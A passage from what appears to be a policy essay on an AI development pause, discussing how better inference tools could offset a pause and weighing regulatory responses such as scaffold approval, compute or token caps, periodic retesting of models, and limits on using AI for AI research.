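How much these gains would undermine a pause depends on how fast models would otherwise have improved. Fist and colleagues say that AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity, so one doubling from better tools would cancel about that much of a pause in each field. To cancel a pause of several years, better tools would have to keep doubling capabilities, which seems unlikely with fixed weights. In the software fault example, going from 20 attempts to 60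 adds 31 percentage points, but going from 60 to 120 adds fewer than five.

### Capping the gains or accepting them

To limit these gains, a government could restrict research on inference, as MIRI's draft would. This would be hard to enforce, because every company that pays for inference has a reason to make it cheaper and can test many ideas on a few chips. A government could instead require approval for scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Cankaya says the tap-based system could check that data centres ran only approved models and scaffolds, and only for uses that were not on a banned list. Applied strictly, this would slow ordinary product development, because developers would have to wait for the regulator to approve their changes.

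Limiting the total amount of inference would interfere less with individual products. MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body restrict how fast chips calculate or move data, and let its council limit how many new chips factories make. But if efficiency kept improving 1.8-fold a year, the same chips would do almost six times as much work after three years. To keep the total constant, the technical body would have to cut the permitted computation by 44% every year. A limit on tokens would avoid this problem, although better tools would still let people do more with each token.

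For most uses, it seems better to accept the gains, because they are a large part of the economic value that allowing inference is meant to preserve. The regulator could retest each approved model every few months with the best available tools and ample compute, and restrict it if it had acquired a dangerous ability. The tests would have to cover many copies working together, since customers could use the model that way.

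AI research needs a stricter rule. The AI Futures Project proposes allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, but this would not work for long in a pause, because after nine months every approved model would qualify. A regulator could instead set a fixed list of older models that may help with AI research, or ban the use of AI for this work altogether. Either way, auditors would have to recognise AI research, and the project thinks they could learn to do so with some trial and error. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give them up if companies used them to get around the rule.
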